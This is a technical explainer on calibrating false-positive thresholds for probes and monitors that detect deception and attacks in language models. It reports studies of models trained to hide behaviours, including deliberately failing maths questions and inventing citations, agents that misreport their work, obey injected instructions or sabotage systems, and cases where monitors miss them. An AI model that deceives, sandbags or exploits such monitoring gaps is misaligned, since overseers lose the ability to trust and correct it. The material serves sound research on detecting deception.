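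The effect is weaker if the scores within an answer tend to be high or low together. If the scores of any two tokens in an answer have a correlation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the averages is √((1 + 99 × 0.25)/100), or about 0.51. The correct threshold is 1.18, roughly half the pooled one.

Cooney and colleagues do not state which effect occurred. But if only the threshold changed, the fall in detection means the corrected threshold was higher, so the pooled threshold was too low and the original FPR per answer was above 1%.

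Short answers with high scores could explain this, but so could a few answers that each contain many extremely high scores. Suppose all 100 answers have 100 tokens, and two of them contain 40 extremely high scores each. Those 80 tokens make up 0.8% of the pool, so the pooled threshold falls among the ordinary tokens. The mean scores of both unusual answers can then exceed the threshold, which gives an FPR of 2%.

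Cooney and colleagues note that one might not have expected the discrepancy to matter much, although Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had already warned that their thresholds were unstable and that small changes, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate. Cooney's "did you lie?" probe avoids the discrepancy because it reads the activations at a single token, the model's yes or no. Each answer has one score, so the percentile over tokens is also the percentile over answers.

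### How false alarms accumulate

A correct threshold for answers can still produce too many false alarms per conversation. Let *p* be the FPR for one answer, so that a harmless answer has a probability of 1 − *p* of raising no alarm. If the *n* answers in a conversation are independent, the probability that none of them raises an alarm is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The FPR for the conversation is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

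The same formula applies to the steps of an agent's run, or to any other unit with several chances to raise an alarm:

| FPR for one chance | 10 chances | 20 chances | 100 chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 64.2% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 18.2% | 63.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 9.5% |

Answers in the same conversation are rarely independent, but Gao gives bounds that hold anyway. The FPR for the unit is at least *p* and at most *np* or 100%, whichever is smaller. It equals *p* if either every answer in a harmless conversation raises an alarm or none does, and *np* if no harmless conversation has more than one alarm. For ten chances at 5% each, the range is 5% to 50%. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* counts its 5% per call, so if every episode had ten calls, the share of harmless episodes with an alarm could be anywhere in this range.

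More data on single answers cannot narrow this range, because the FPR per conversation depends on how alarms cluster within conversations. A developer who wants an FPR of at most 1% for ten-answer conversations could set the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% per answer. The upper bound guarantees that this meets the target, but the threshold is stricter than necessary if the alarms cluster. A better method is to give each harmless conversation one score, such as its highest answer score, and choose the threshold that 1% of conversations exceed, because these scores already reflect the clustering.

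More chances to raise an alarm also increase the detection rate, sometimes because of false alarms. Suppose an agent's run has nine harmless steps and one lie, and the probe misses the lie. At an FPR of 5% per step, the harmless steps have a 37% chance of raising at least one alarm if they are independent. A test that counts flagged runs would record that false alarm as a detection.

Cunningham and colleagues' monitor can raise an alarm at any token, and one alarm blocks the rest of the exchange, so they count whole exchanges when they set the threshold. Their training labels also apply to whole exchanges. This is a problem when two exchanges begin with the same harmless text but only one later becomes harmful. Standard training would push the score of the shared beginning towards 0.5, because half of its labels are "harmful".

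Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving more weight in training to the positions where the probe's smoothed score is high. Training then penalizes the probe only slightly for giving the shared beginning a low score, but heavily for a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange. In their tests, combining this weighting with the rolling mean stopped more attacks than either did alone.

### Very long prompts

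On their long coding prompts, Kramár and colleagues measured missed attacks as well as false alarms, still using the thresholds they had set on short prompts:

| Probe | False alarms, short | False alarms, long | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 99.13% |
| Linear, highest exponential moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.73% |
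| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 87.88% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax, standard version | 0.3% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.4% |
| Selected probe, highest rolling attention average | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 3.03% |

The mean fails because it dilutes short attacks. A 90-token attack in a 900,000-token prompt gets only one ten-thousandth of the weight in the average. The attention probe has a similar problem, since small weights on hundreds of thousands of harmless tokens add up.

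MultiMax has the opposite problem. It uses several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up each head's highest token score. This makes a short attack hard to miss, but the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of tokens. Suppose one in a million harmless tokens scores high enough to raise an alarm on its own. If tokens were independent, the FPR would be 0.1% for prompts of 1,000 tokens and 59% for prompts of 900,000.

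The standard version of MultiMax flagged only 7.76% of the same prompts, so length alone does not explain the 82.14%. Part of the difference may be due to chance in training. Kramár and colleagues trained each type of probe from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest error on validation data. MultiMax probes varied unusually widely between starting points. The validation data contained no long prompts, so this selection could not screen out a probe that raised too many false alarms on them.

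The selected probe takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest. It handled long prompts well even though its training data contained none. Training the ordinary attention probe on long prompts also worked, but training cost 22 times as much. It reduced the share of long attacks the probe missed from 87.88% to 1.34%, with a false positive rate of 1.17%.

A developer could instead set separate thresholds for short and long prompts. A higher threshold for long prompts would reduce MultiMax's false alarms, but the probe might miss some attacks. A lower threshold would help the mean probe only if an attack raised the average score by more than that average varies among harmless prompts, which is unlikely when the attack is 90 tokens out of 900,000.

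These results don't contradict McKenzie and colleagues' finding that the mean is among the best rules, because none of their texts was longer than about 4,000 tokens. But the trade-off also appeared in Kramár and colleagues' multi-turn conversations, which are much shorter than their long prompts. The linear probe with the exponential moving average flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security and missed 5.41% of the attacks. With the mean, it flagged only 8.20% of those conversations but missed 63.32% of the attacks.

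### Repeated attempts by agents

An agent may attempt the same task several times, so even a whole run may not be the right unit. Gao used AgentDojo, a test in which an agent reads tool output containing a malicious instruction. The agent attempted each case up to ten times and obeyed the instruction only some of the time. Gao counted all the attempts at a case as one unit.

A case can then be both harmless and harmful. Of the 82 cases in the test, 75 had at least one safe attempt, 38 had at least one unsafe attempt, and 31 had both. Gao counts a false alarm if any safe attempt scores above the threshold and a detection if any unsafe attempt does, so one case can count as both. These rates therefore differ from the usual FPR and detection rate, for which every case is either harmless or a target.

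The number of attempts also affects the threshold, because the highest of ten scores tends to be higher than a single score. Gao recalculated the threshold for each number of attempts, aiming for an FPR of at most 5%. A comparison monitor without access to the activations detected 5 of 14 unsafe cases with one attempt each, but only 2 of 38 with ten. The groups are small and contain different cases, so the stricter threshold may not explain the whole drop. Gao warns against using results for ten attempts to judge a system that runs each task once. The ten-attempt results also don't apply to a system that stops at the first alarm, because the later attempts would never happen.

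The best unit is usually the one that a false alarm directly affects. If a reviewer reads the whole run after any alarm, a second alarm in the same run adds little work, so the run is the natural unit. If every alarm blocks an answer, the developer should count answers and also check how many users have a conversation interrupted.

Larger units leave fewer cases for setting and testing the threshold. In another of Gao's tests, agents using business software produced 2,237 recorded steps across 173 runs. Many runs were variants of the same task, so Gao grouped them by task template, which left only 28 harmless units.

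## Computing the threshold from a limited sample

Once every harmless unit has a single score, the researcher finds the threshold by sorting and counting. With 1,000 control answers and a 1% target, the steps are:

1. Run the probe on all 1,000 answers and give each answer one score.
2. Sort the scores from highest to lowest.
3. Set the threshold equal to the eleventh-highest score.
4. Flag any new answer that scores strictly above it.

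With 1,000 control answers, setting the threshold at the eleventh-highest score leaves ten answers, or 1%, above it. Statisticians call a score defined by its rank an order statistic. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) uses the same rule for detectors of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. One of its calibration sets has only 200 harmless prompts, so at a 1% target two prompts score above the threshold.

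Some software interpolates between neighbouring scores instead of picking one as the threshold. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) does this, although it sets its thresholds using harmful examples. Interpolation changes the number of control answers above the threshold by at most one.

The threshold is set to flag 1% of the calibration set, so the FPR on that set is not evidence that the monitor will flag 1% of other harmless answers.

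### Ties

Suppose that, of 1,000 control answers, four score above 0.9 and the next 50 all score exactly 0.9. The eleventh-highest score is 0.9. A strict rule, which flags only scores above 0.9, catches four answers, or 0.4%. A looser rule, which also flags scores of 0.9, catches 54, or 5.4%. No threshold gives 1%. The strict rule produces fewer false alarms, so it is the right one for a cap on the FPR. Gao also uses the strict rule, after correcting files that had recorded the looser one. The correction changed no decisions because no test score equaled a threshold.

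Probes add up thousands of activations, so their scores rarely tie unless the software rounds them heavily. Ties are common when a language model states its own score. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o how likely it was that an email was phishing. Across almost 40,000 emails, Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. With a target FPR of 1%, the usual threshold for Claude flagged 4.0% of legitimate test emails. A stricter threshold reduced this to 0.8%, but detection fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. For GPT-4o, the stricter threshold reduced the FPR from 1.5% to 0.1% and detection from 88.7% to 56.4%.

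Averaging several answers from the model gives finer scores. When Bista and colleagues let GPT-4o's answers vary, averaging three of them gave a detection rate of 73.2%, compared with 28.5% for a single answer, both at an FPR of about 0.5%. They also broke ties at random, which raised GPT-4o's detection rate to 80.0%, but 17.2% of the decisions then depended on a random number, so the same email could get different treatment on different days.

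### How far the true rate can be from the target

The true FPR is the share of *all* harmless answers that would score above the threshold, including those the researcher never collected. A different sample of 1,000 would have a different eleventh-highest score, so the threshold and its true FPR would also be different.

We can calculate how much it varies without knowing anything about the probe. Label each control answer with the share of all harmless answers that score higher. An answer has a 1% chance of being in the top 1%, a 2% chance of being in the top 2%, and so on, so without ties these labels behave like random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The true FPR at the eleventh-highest score is the eleventh-smallest label. For *m* independent units and a threshold at the *r*-th highest score, it follows a Beta distribution:

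true FPR ~ Beta(*r*, *m* + 1 − *r*)

*FARE* (2026) uses this formula in image forensics, and it applies to any detector that outputs a score. For 1,000 answers and a 1% target it gives an average of 11/1,001, or 1.1%, and a 95% range from about 0.55% to 1.8%. Other samples give:

| Harmless units | Target | Units above the threshold | 95% range for the true FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 2 | 0.3% to 3.6% |
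| 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 0.55% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 100 | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.02% to 0.56% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.055% to 0.18% |

The relative uncertainty in the true FPR depends mostly on how many units lie above the threshold. With ten units above it, the true FPR could be anywhere from about half to almost twice the target, whether those ten are 1% of 1,000 or 0.1% of 10,000. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) calibrates on 10,000 WildChat prompts, which is enough for a fairly precise 1% threshold but not for a precise 0.1% one.

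Experiments that redraw the control set show the same spread. *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision-Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) calibrated a watermark detector 20 times to a target FPR of 5%, each time on a random 200 of 1,000 cases, and measured the FPR on the other 800. The measured FPR ranged from about 2.4% to 8.6%, with a standard deviation of 1.82 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 1.7 points with samples of this size, so a detector's FPR can be well above target even when nothing is wrong with the detector.

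Bista and colleagues varied the size of the calibration set for BERT, a small classifier, with a target FPR of 1%. The standard deviation of the FPR was 0.6 percentage points with 100 legitimate emails, 0.3 with 500 and 0.2 with 1,000. They recommend using at least 1,000.

A paper's confidence intervals may not account for how much the threshold would vary if the calibration were repeated. *The Entanglement Wall* gives 95% intervals for the error rates at the thresholds it obtained, and notes that they exclude this variation.

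### A threshold with stated confidence

The usual rule makes the true FPR about right on average, but often leaves it above the target. With 1,000 control answers, the true FPR has a 58% chance of exceeding a 1% target. Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets and set a threshold on each with a 5% target. Only about half of the thresholds had a true FPR below 5%. Estimating the FPR by five-fold cross-validation did no better.

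Their remedy is to choose a higher order statistic. The true FPR at the *r*-th highest score exceeds the target α only if fewer than *r* control units landed in the true top α of harmless scores. Each unit lands there with probability α, so the chance of this error is a sum of binomial probabilities:

P(true FPR > α) ≤ the sum, for *i* from 0 to *r* − 1, of C(*m*, *i*) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ᵐ⁻ⁱ

where C(*m*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* units out of *m*. The researcher picks an acceptable chance of error, δ, often 5%, and uses the largest *r* for which the sum is at most δ. Without ties the bound is exact. With ties and the strict rule, the real chance of error can only be smaller.

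For 1,000 control answers, a 1% target and a δ of 5%, the sum is 2.9% at *r* = 5 and 6.6% at *r* = 6. The threshold is therefore the fifth-highest score, with four control answers above it rather than the ten that a 1% rate would give. With 10,000 answers, the same rule allows 83 above the threshold rather than 100, so a larger sample gives the same guarantee with a much smaller margin below the target (0.83% flagged instead of 0.4%).

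Gao does the same calculation with the Beta distribution, finding the value that the true FPR has a 95% probability of being below. With the threshold at the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores, this upper bound is 0.91%. It would be above 1% with the threshold at the sixth-highest.

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee, which holds only on average over all the calibration sets a researcher might have drawn. For false alarms, it requires

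(units above the threshold + 1) / (*m* + 1) ≤ α

For 1,000 answers this allows nine above the threshold:

| Rule | Control answers above the threshold | Average true FPR | Chance that the true FPR exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual percentile | 10 | 1.10% | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 1.00% | 46% |
| Beta bound at 95% confidence | 4 | 0.50% | 3% |

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee for monitors that check a model's output step by step, using a different formula for the stricter one. Both kept false alarms within their targets. On mathematics problems, the monitors caught more wrong solutions under the average guarantee. Schirmer and colleagues suggest the stricter guarantee when a violation would have serious consequences and there are enough calibration data.

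A developer usually calibrates once and then uses that threshold on every user. A guarantee about the average FPR over possible calibration sets is therefore of little use to a developer whose own set produced a threshold with an FPR of 1.8%. The average guarantee is probably enough for comparing probes in research, where such errors partly cancel out over many probes and datasets.

### The smallest sample that supports a threshold

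The strictest threshold the data can support is the highest harmless score, *r* = 1. The sum then has a single term, (1 − α)ᵐ, which is the chance that none of the *m* units landed in the true top α. Setting (1 − α)ᵐ ≤ δ and taking logarithms gives

*m* ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

The inequality changes direction because log(1 − α) is negative. At 95% confidence, the minimum sizes are:

| Target FPR | Calculation | Minimum harmless units |
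|---|---|---|
| 10% | log 0.05 / log 0.9 = 28.4 | 29 |
| 5% | log 0.05 / log 0.95 = 58.4 | 59 |
| 1% | log 0.05 / log 0.99 = 298.1 | 299 |
| 0.1% | log 0.05 / log 0.999 = 2,994.2 | 2,995 |

For small targets, the minimum sample size is roughly three divided by the target. If the highest score fails the test, every lower score fails too, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. More training data can improve detection, but it doesn't help meet the guarantee, which depends only on the harmless units kept aside for calibration.

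Some published calibration sets are too small to establish at 95% confidence that the FPR is below 1%, though their thresholds may still be good. With Tehabsim and colleagues' 200 prompts, even a threshold set at the highest score would have a 13% chance of a true FPR above 1%. *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests probes for encoded output from agents, recalibrates on 100 harmless examples, where that chance is 37%.

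A sample of the minimum size also tends to make the threshold stricter than the target requires. With 299 harmless answers, the threshold has to be the highest score among them, and the true FPR averages 1 in 300, a third of what the target allows. If one odd answer scores far above the rest, it sets the threshold, and the monitor will miss any deceptive answer that scores lower.

### Gao's four tests and the monitor that abstained

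Gao's October 2026 study applies the stricter rule to activation monitors in four settings:

- *Models Under Pressure* uses McKenzie and colleagues' high-stakes conversations. The monitor classifies the input.
- *LASR* asks whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, before it has written anything.
- *AgentDojo*, the test with repeated attempts, asks whether an agent will obey a malicious instruction.
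- *ST-WebAgentBench* asks whether an agent using business software will fail at its task. The monitor reads the activations before each action in the browser.

In each setting, Gao compared a monitor that uses the activations with one that uses only visible information, such as the text, and with a combination of the two.

Gao divided the units into three groups, for training the monitors, setting the thresholds (calibration) and testing. In AgentDojo these groups had 345, 119 and 119 cases, and no user task appeared in more than one group. Gao fixed each monitor's layer, aggregation rule and weights before calibration. Gao then set the thresholds using only scores from harmless cases in the calibration group, and froze them before running the test once. Gao kept crashed runs in the records and did not replace them.

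The first two settings give weaker evidence because Gao had already seen results on those benchmarks. In LASR's published split, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the training data, and 52 of those were in the part Gao used for calibration. Gao therefore reported separate results for the other 762 requests.

The table shows how many harmless calibration units the rule allowed above the threshold, with the 95% upper bound on the true FPR in brackets:

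| Setting | Harmless calibration units | 5% target | 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0 (4.2%) | 2 (8.8%) |
| LASR | 372 | 11 (4.8%) | 27 (9.9%) |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 1 (4.7%) | 4 (8.9%) |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | no threshold | no threshold |

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 harmless calibration units, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% target. Even with the threshold at the highest of the 23 scores, the upper bound on the FPR is 12.2%. Gao's rule then sets the threshold to infinity, so the monitor abstains and never raises an alarm. Its FPR and detection rate in the test were therefore both zero. Gao does not count the zero FPR as a success, and prints dashes instead of rates for this setting.

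The activation monitor's AUROC of 0.87 would not have revealed the problem, and neither would a standard percentile function, which returns a number whether it is given 23 scores or 23,000. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026), a study of probes that predict robots' failures, includes a calibration method that also abstains when no threshold passes its test.

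A developer whose sample is too small can collect more harmless units, accept a higher FPR or accept a lower confidence level. At 90% confidence, 22 units are enough for a 10% FPR target, so Gao's 23 would have been enough. But a developer who lowers the confidence level only after finding that the sample is too small can make almost any sample count as large enough.

The choice of unit can also determine whether a threshold exists. When Gao counted a single attempt at each AgentDojo case instead of ten, fewer cases had a safe attempt to calibrate on, so only four of the ten single-attempt versions had enough harmless units for a 5% threshold.

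### New seeds, new layers and rounding

The Beta bound applies to a fixed probe. Retraining the probe with a different random seed or moving it to another layer can shift all its scores, so the developer has to set the threshold again. Tehabsim and colleagues do this whenever they change their detectors' reference examples.

After recalibration the bound holds again, but detection may differ. Most of the evidence on this concerns AUROC, which changes little:

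- In one of Kramár and colleagues' comparisons, the best seed beat the median seed by 0.011 on average. The gap between the best type of probe and the linear probe was 0.109.
- In *MIRAGE*, the standard deviation between seeds was at most 0.006.
- In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the choice between three layers explained only 2.7% of the variance.

These results are compatible with Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' warning that probing a different layer could greatly change the detection rate, because the threshold depends on the highest 1% of harmless scores, which barely affect AUROC. To learn how stable a monitor is, a developer should therefore retrain the probe several times, recalibrate each version and compare the detection rates.

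The same probe can give slightly different scores to the same text, because the way requests are grouped affects how the activations are rounded. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) found that these differences flipped 0.076% of probe decisions on prompts. This is negligible for a 1% target, but perhaps not for a 0.1% target. It would help to compare this figure with the variation between training seeds, which the paper lists as still to be measured.

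### What the guarantee assumes

The units must be independent, and answers from the same conversation rarely are. If 1,000 answers come from 100 conversations, and all ten answers in each conversation have the same score, the researcher has only 100 independent units, too few for a 1% threshold. Tong and colleagues name this requirement as a limitation of their method.

New harmless cases must also come from the same distribution as the calibration set. More calibration data cannot fix a mismatch. In AgentDojo, a threshold that met Gao's 10% target in calibration flagged almost twice that share of harmless test cases.

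The researcher must set the threshold on data the probe was not trained on, without looking at the test labels. Training lowers the scores of the harmless examples it uses, so a threshold set on those examples would probably be too low for new ones.

Choosing among many probes also weakens the guarantee. Suppose a developer calibrates 20 probes at 95% confidence and keeps the one that detects the most deception. On average, up to one of the 20 has a true FPR above the target. Such a probe's threshold is too low, which also raises its detection rate, so the developer is more likely to pick it. Recalibrating the chosen probe on fresh harmless data avoids this problem.

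Even when all these assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that gave each answer a random score would also satisfy it, but would flag deceptive answers no more often than harmless ones.

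## How much is still detected at a strict threshold

In the running example, the probe has an AUROC of 0.92 but misses 40 of the 100 deceptive answers at a 1% FPR and 65 at 0.1%. Published probes show similar and sometimes larger losses, which are hard to predict from their AUROC.

AUROC averages over all pairs of one deceptive answer and one harmless chat, but a deceptive answer raises an alarm at a strict threshold only if it outscores nearly all the harmless chats. Suppose every deceptive answer scores above 98% of harmless chats and below the other 2%. The AUROC is 0.98, but the monitor detects nothing at a 1% FPR because the threshold lies within that top 2%. Without assumptions about the shape of the score distributions, an AUROC of 0.95 is compatible with any detection rate from 0% to 96% at a 1% FPR.

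*PSA*, a forum post addressed to alignment researchers, recommends reporting detection rates at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and plotting ROC curves on logarithmic axes. On a linear axis, everything below 1% takes up a hundredth of the width. A logarithmic axis gives the range from 0.1% to 1% as much room as the range from 1% to 10%.

### When the scores follow bell curves

A simple model shows what detection rate to expect from a given AUROC. Suppose harmless scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deceptive scores follow the same curve shifted up by *d*. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random harmless one then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

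AUROC = Φ(*d* / √2)

detection rate = Φ(*d* − *z*)

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*, and *z* is the threshold. For an AUROC of 0.95, *d* is 1.645 × √2, or 2.33. The threshold for a 1% FPR is also 2.33. The average deceptive answer scores exactly at the threshold, so the monitor detects half of them.

| AUROC | Detected at 5% FPR | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
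| 0.75 | 25% | 9% | 2% |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| 0.98 | 90% | 72% | 43% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 58% |

Differences between high AUROCs matter more than they seem to. An increase from 0.95 to 0.99 more than doubles detection at a 0.1% FPR.

The two curves need not be equally wide. If deceptive scores have a standard deviation of *s*, the AUROC is Φ(*d* / √(1 + *s*²)) and the detection rate is Φ((*d* − *z*) / *s*). All three rows below have an AUROC of 0.95:

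| Spread of deceptive scores | Detected at 5% FPR | At 1% | At 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half that of harmless scores | 65% | 16% | 0.6% |
| Equal | 75% | 50% | 22% |
| Twice that of harmless scores | 85% | 75% | 62% |

Few deceptive answers reach a strict threshold when harmless scores are more spread out than deceptive ones, because the threshold has to be far above the harmless average. If deceptive scores are more spread out, many of them are far above any harmless score and are still detected.

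### Agents that misreport their work

Detection can fall sharply on AgentDecept, a benchmark from Zhang and colleagues (October 2026). Each of its 477 tasks gives an agent a reason to misreport, such as an order from a superior or a corrupted file. A language model labelled the misleading reports by comparing each report with the record of the agent's actions and voting three times.

The researchers trained separate probes for false claims, concealment and evasive wording. Each run's score is its highest token score. A combined monitor raises an alarm if any of the three probes does.

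| Monitor | Deceptive runs | AUROC | Detected at 1% FPR | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 37 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three | 39 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

If benign and deceptive scores followed normal distributions of equal width, an AUROC of 0.979 would give 71% detection at a 1% false positive rate (FPR) and 89% at 5%. The probe for false claims does far worse at 1%, catching 7 of the 37 deceptive runs, and better at 5%, catching all 37. The other 30 runs score between those two thresholds, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes how many are detected.

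The 18.9% is 7 out of 37 runs, so the 95% interval is about 8% to 35%. Zhang and colleagues also count false alarms per neutral turn but detections per run. Runs average 16 turns, so a 1% FPR per turn could mean a false alarm in about 15% of runs if turns were independent.

The high AUROC makes that unlikely here, assuming it was computed over whole runs. Any harmless run above the 1% threshold scores higher than all 30 deceptive runs below it. If more than about 2.6% of harmless runs were above the threshold, these misranked pairs alone would pull the AUROC below 0.979.

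### Detection in Gao's tests

Gao set thresholds with the stricter rule described in the previous section, which keeps the FPR below the target with 95% confidence. The table gives results for a 5% target, with the FPR that Gao measured on the test cases:

| Test | Monitor | AUROC | Detected | Measured FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes conversations | Text only | 0.940 | 37.8% | 0.3% |
| | Activations | 0.945 | 50.0% | 1.0% |
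| | Both | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% |
| Refusals | Text only | 0.899 | 61.3% | 4.7% |
| | Activations | 0.934 | 71.9% | 1.8% |
| | Both | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% |
| Agents given malicious instructions | Text only | 0.786 | 5.3% | 2.7% |
| | Activations | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% |
| | Both | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% |

None of these monitors reached the 80% detection rate that Gao required. But the 64.2% and 71.9% detection rates are better than they look, because the measured FPRs were well below 5%. At those FPRs, bell-curve score distributions of equal width with the same AUROCs would give only 48% and 57%. In the high-stakes test, a calibration set of more than 69 harmless cases would probably have allowed a lower threshold and more detections.

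Activations clearly helped in the first two tests. Adding them to the text monitor for high-stakes conversations raised the AUROC by less than 0.02 but increased detection by 26.5 percentage points (95% interval 15 to 43). Part of this gain may come from where the thresholds fell, since the text monitor's measured FPR was half that of the combined monitor. The text monitor was also a simple classifier based on wording, and a capable language model might have done better.

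For refusals, the text monitor was a stronger baseline because it also used forecasts from a 14-billion-parameter language model. Adding activations still raised detection by 10.6 points, and by 8.3 points on the 762 requests not in the training data. With a 10% target, the gains shrank to 4.1 points for refusals and 7.6 points for high-stakes conversations, where the interval includes zero.

Activations brought no such gain for agents given malicious instructions. One secondary monitor, which averages activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 5% target it detected none of the 38 unsafe cases and raised no false alarms. At the 10% target it detected four of the unsafe cases.

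The AUROC of 0.922 and the detection rate of zero aren't directly comparable, because the first was calculated over single attempts and the second over cases of up to ten attempts. Gao had decided in advance to require at least 40 unsafe cases, and classed the test as too small because it had only 38. With no detections in that many cases, the true detection rate could still be as high as 9%.

### Poor ranking or a misplaced threshold

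A probe can have a low detection rate for two reasons. It may rank too many harmless cases above the target cases, so that no threshold gives both few false alarms and good detection. Fixing this requires a better probe. Or it may rank the cases well but have its threshold in the wrong place, which requires only recalibration.

The models that Cooney and colleagues trained to lie show how hard the two can be to tell apart. The researchers fine-tuned two versions of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen model, each time to hide one of seven behaviours, such as inventing citations or failing maths questions on purpose. This gave 13 models, because one combination did not lie consistently enough. They kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed that it knew what it was hiding.

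For comparison, they also tested the detectors on models that had merely been told to lie about trivia. Both probes had thresholds set at a 1% FPR on Alpaca:

| Probe | AUROC, told to lie | Balanced accuracy | AUROC, trained to lie | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's design | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| "Did you lie?" | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.65 |

The drop in AUROC to 0.75 shows that both probes rank trained lies less accurately than prompted ones, and moving the threshold cannot fix that. If the scores of the two classes follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 limits balanced accuracy to 0.68 at the best threshold.

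The difference between 0.52 and 0.65 must come from something other than AUROC. Balanced accuracy fixes the gap between the two rates:

detection rate − FPR = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

The gap is therefore 4 percentage points for the first probe and 30 for the second, though both figures are approximate because they come from medians over several models. If the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 and a true FPR of 1% would give a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The first probe's 0.52 could thus come from weak ranking and a strict threshold that works as intended, or from a monitor that flags 90% of the lies and 86% of the honest answers.

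The second probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 is higher than it would be if its honest and deceptive scores followed bell curves of equal width and the FPR were 1%. Its scores may be distributed more favourably than that, or the threshold set on Alpaca may have flagged far more than 1% of the honest answers in this test. Detecting 31% of deceptive answers at a 1% FPR and detecting 50% at a 20% FPR both give a balanced accuracy of 0.65. An operator would regard these as very different monitors, but telling them apart requires the detection rate and the FPR separately.

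Cooney and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to hide the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe did well on these models, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning probably caused its trouble with the trained models. The Goldowsky-Dill probe remained near chance, which suggests that it detects this kind of lie poorly whether the model was trained or prompted to tell it.

A more direct check is to move the threshold and measure how much detection improves. In Gao's refusal test, replacing the strict rule with the ordinary 5% percentile raised the activation monitor's detection rate only from 71.9% to 74.8%. Gao concludes that ranking among the highest scores was the main problem there. With a 10% target, the ordinary percentile raised detection from 77.8% to 81.3%, which met the 80% requirement, but the measured FPR was 11.4%.

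### The FIBS probes

The research organisation FAR.AI reports much stronger detection in *Telling FIBS* (October 2026). FAR.AI trained its probes on a new collection of 163,016 conversations, labelled by whether the model says something it believes to be false. Nearly all the labels can be checked against the conversation itself or well-known facts. Several of the probes also read many tokens and layers at once, whereas Cooney and colleagues used single-layer probes.

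In the best-known result, one model secretly promotes a fictional cloud company, Bird Labs, to business customers and denies it when asked. A second model gives the same denial truthfully. A FIBS probe detected 94% of the lies at a 3% false positive rate, with an AUROC of 0.995, even though the researchers had removed the written reasoning.

Bird Labs was the easiest of eight such tests. The other seven use Cooney and colleagues' trained models. Each threshold below allows an FPR of at most 2% on honest denials of goals that the model does not have:

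| Hidden behaviour | AUROC | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Promoting Bird Labs | 1.00 | 94% |
| Steering users towards animal welfare | 0.94 | 50% |
| Flattering Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 42% |
| Inventing citations | 0.91 | 37% |
| Promoting itself over other assistants | 0.90 | 17% |
| Assuming that the user is male | 0.83 | 25% |
| Assuming that the user is female | 0.81 | 48% |
| Failing maths questions on purpose | 0.63 | 5% |

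The median AUROC is 0.91, but the median detection rate is only 40%. AUROC also ranks some tests in a different order than detection rate does. The probe for self-promotion has a higher AUROC than the one for assuming that the user is female (0.90 against 0.81), but it detects 17% of the lies, compared with 48%. If each probe's scores formed two bell curves of equal width, these AUROCs would give detection rates of about 40% and 21%.

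A FIBS probe still ranked responses better than the earlier "did you lie?" probe. In a separate comparison on Cooney and colleagues' seven behaviours, with the written reasoning left in, its median AUROC was 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the earlier probe. The two evaluations used different questions and honest answers, and Cooney and colleagues' figure includes an older version of Qwen, so these differences may explain part of the gap.

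FAR.AI also tested agents that had system-administration work to do and secret instructions to sabotage it, for example by leaking passwords or disabling a firewall. The probe and three text monitors scored the same steps by a large Qwen agent:

| Monitor | AUROC | Detected at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| FIBS probe | 0.980 | 73% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, reading the transcript | 0.976 | 35% |
| The agent's own model, reading the transcript | 0.957 | 42% |
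| GPT-6.1 Sol, reading the transcript | 0.937 | 0% |

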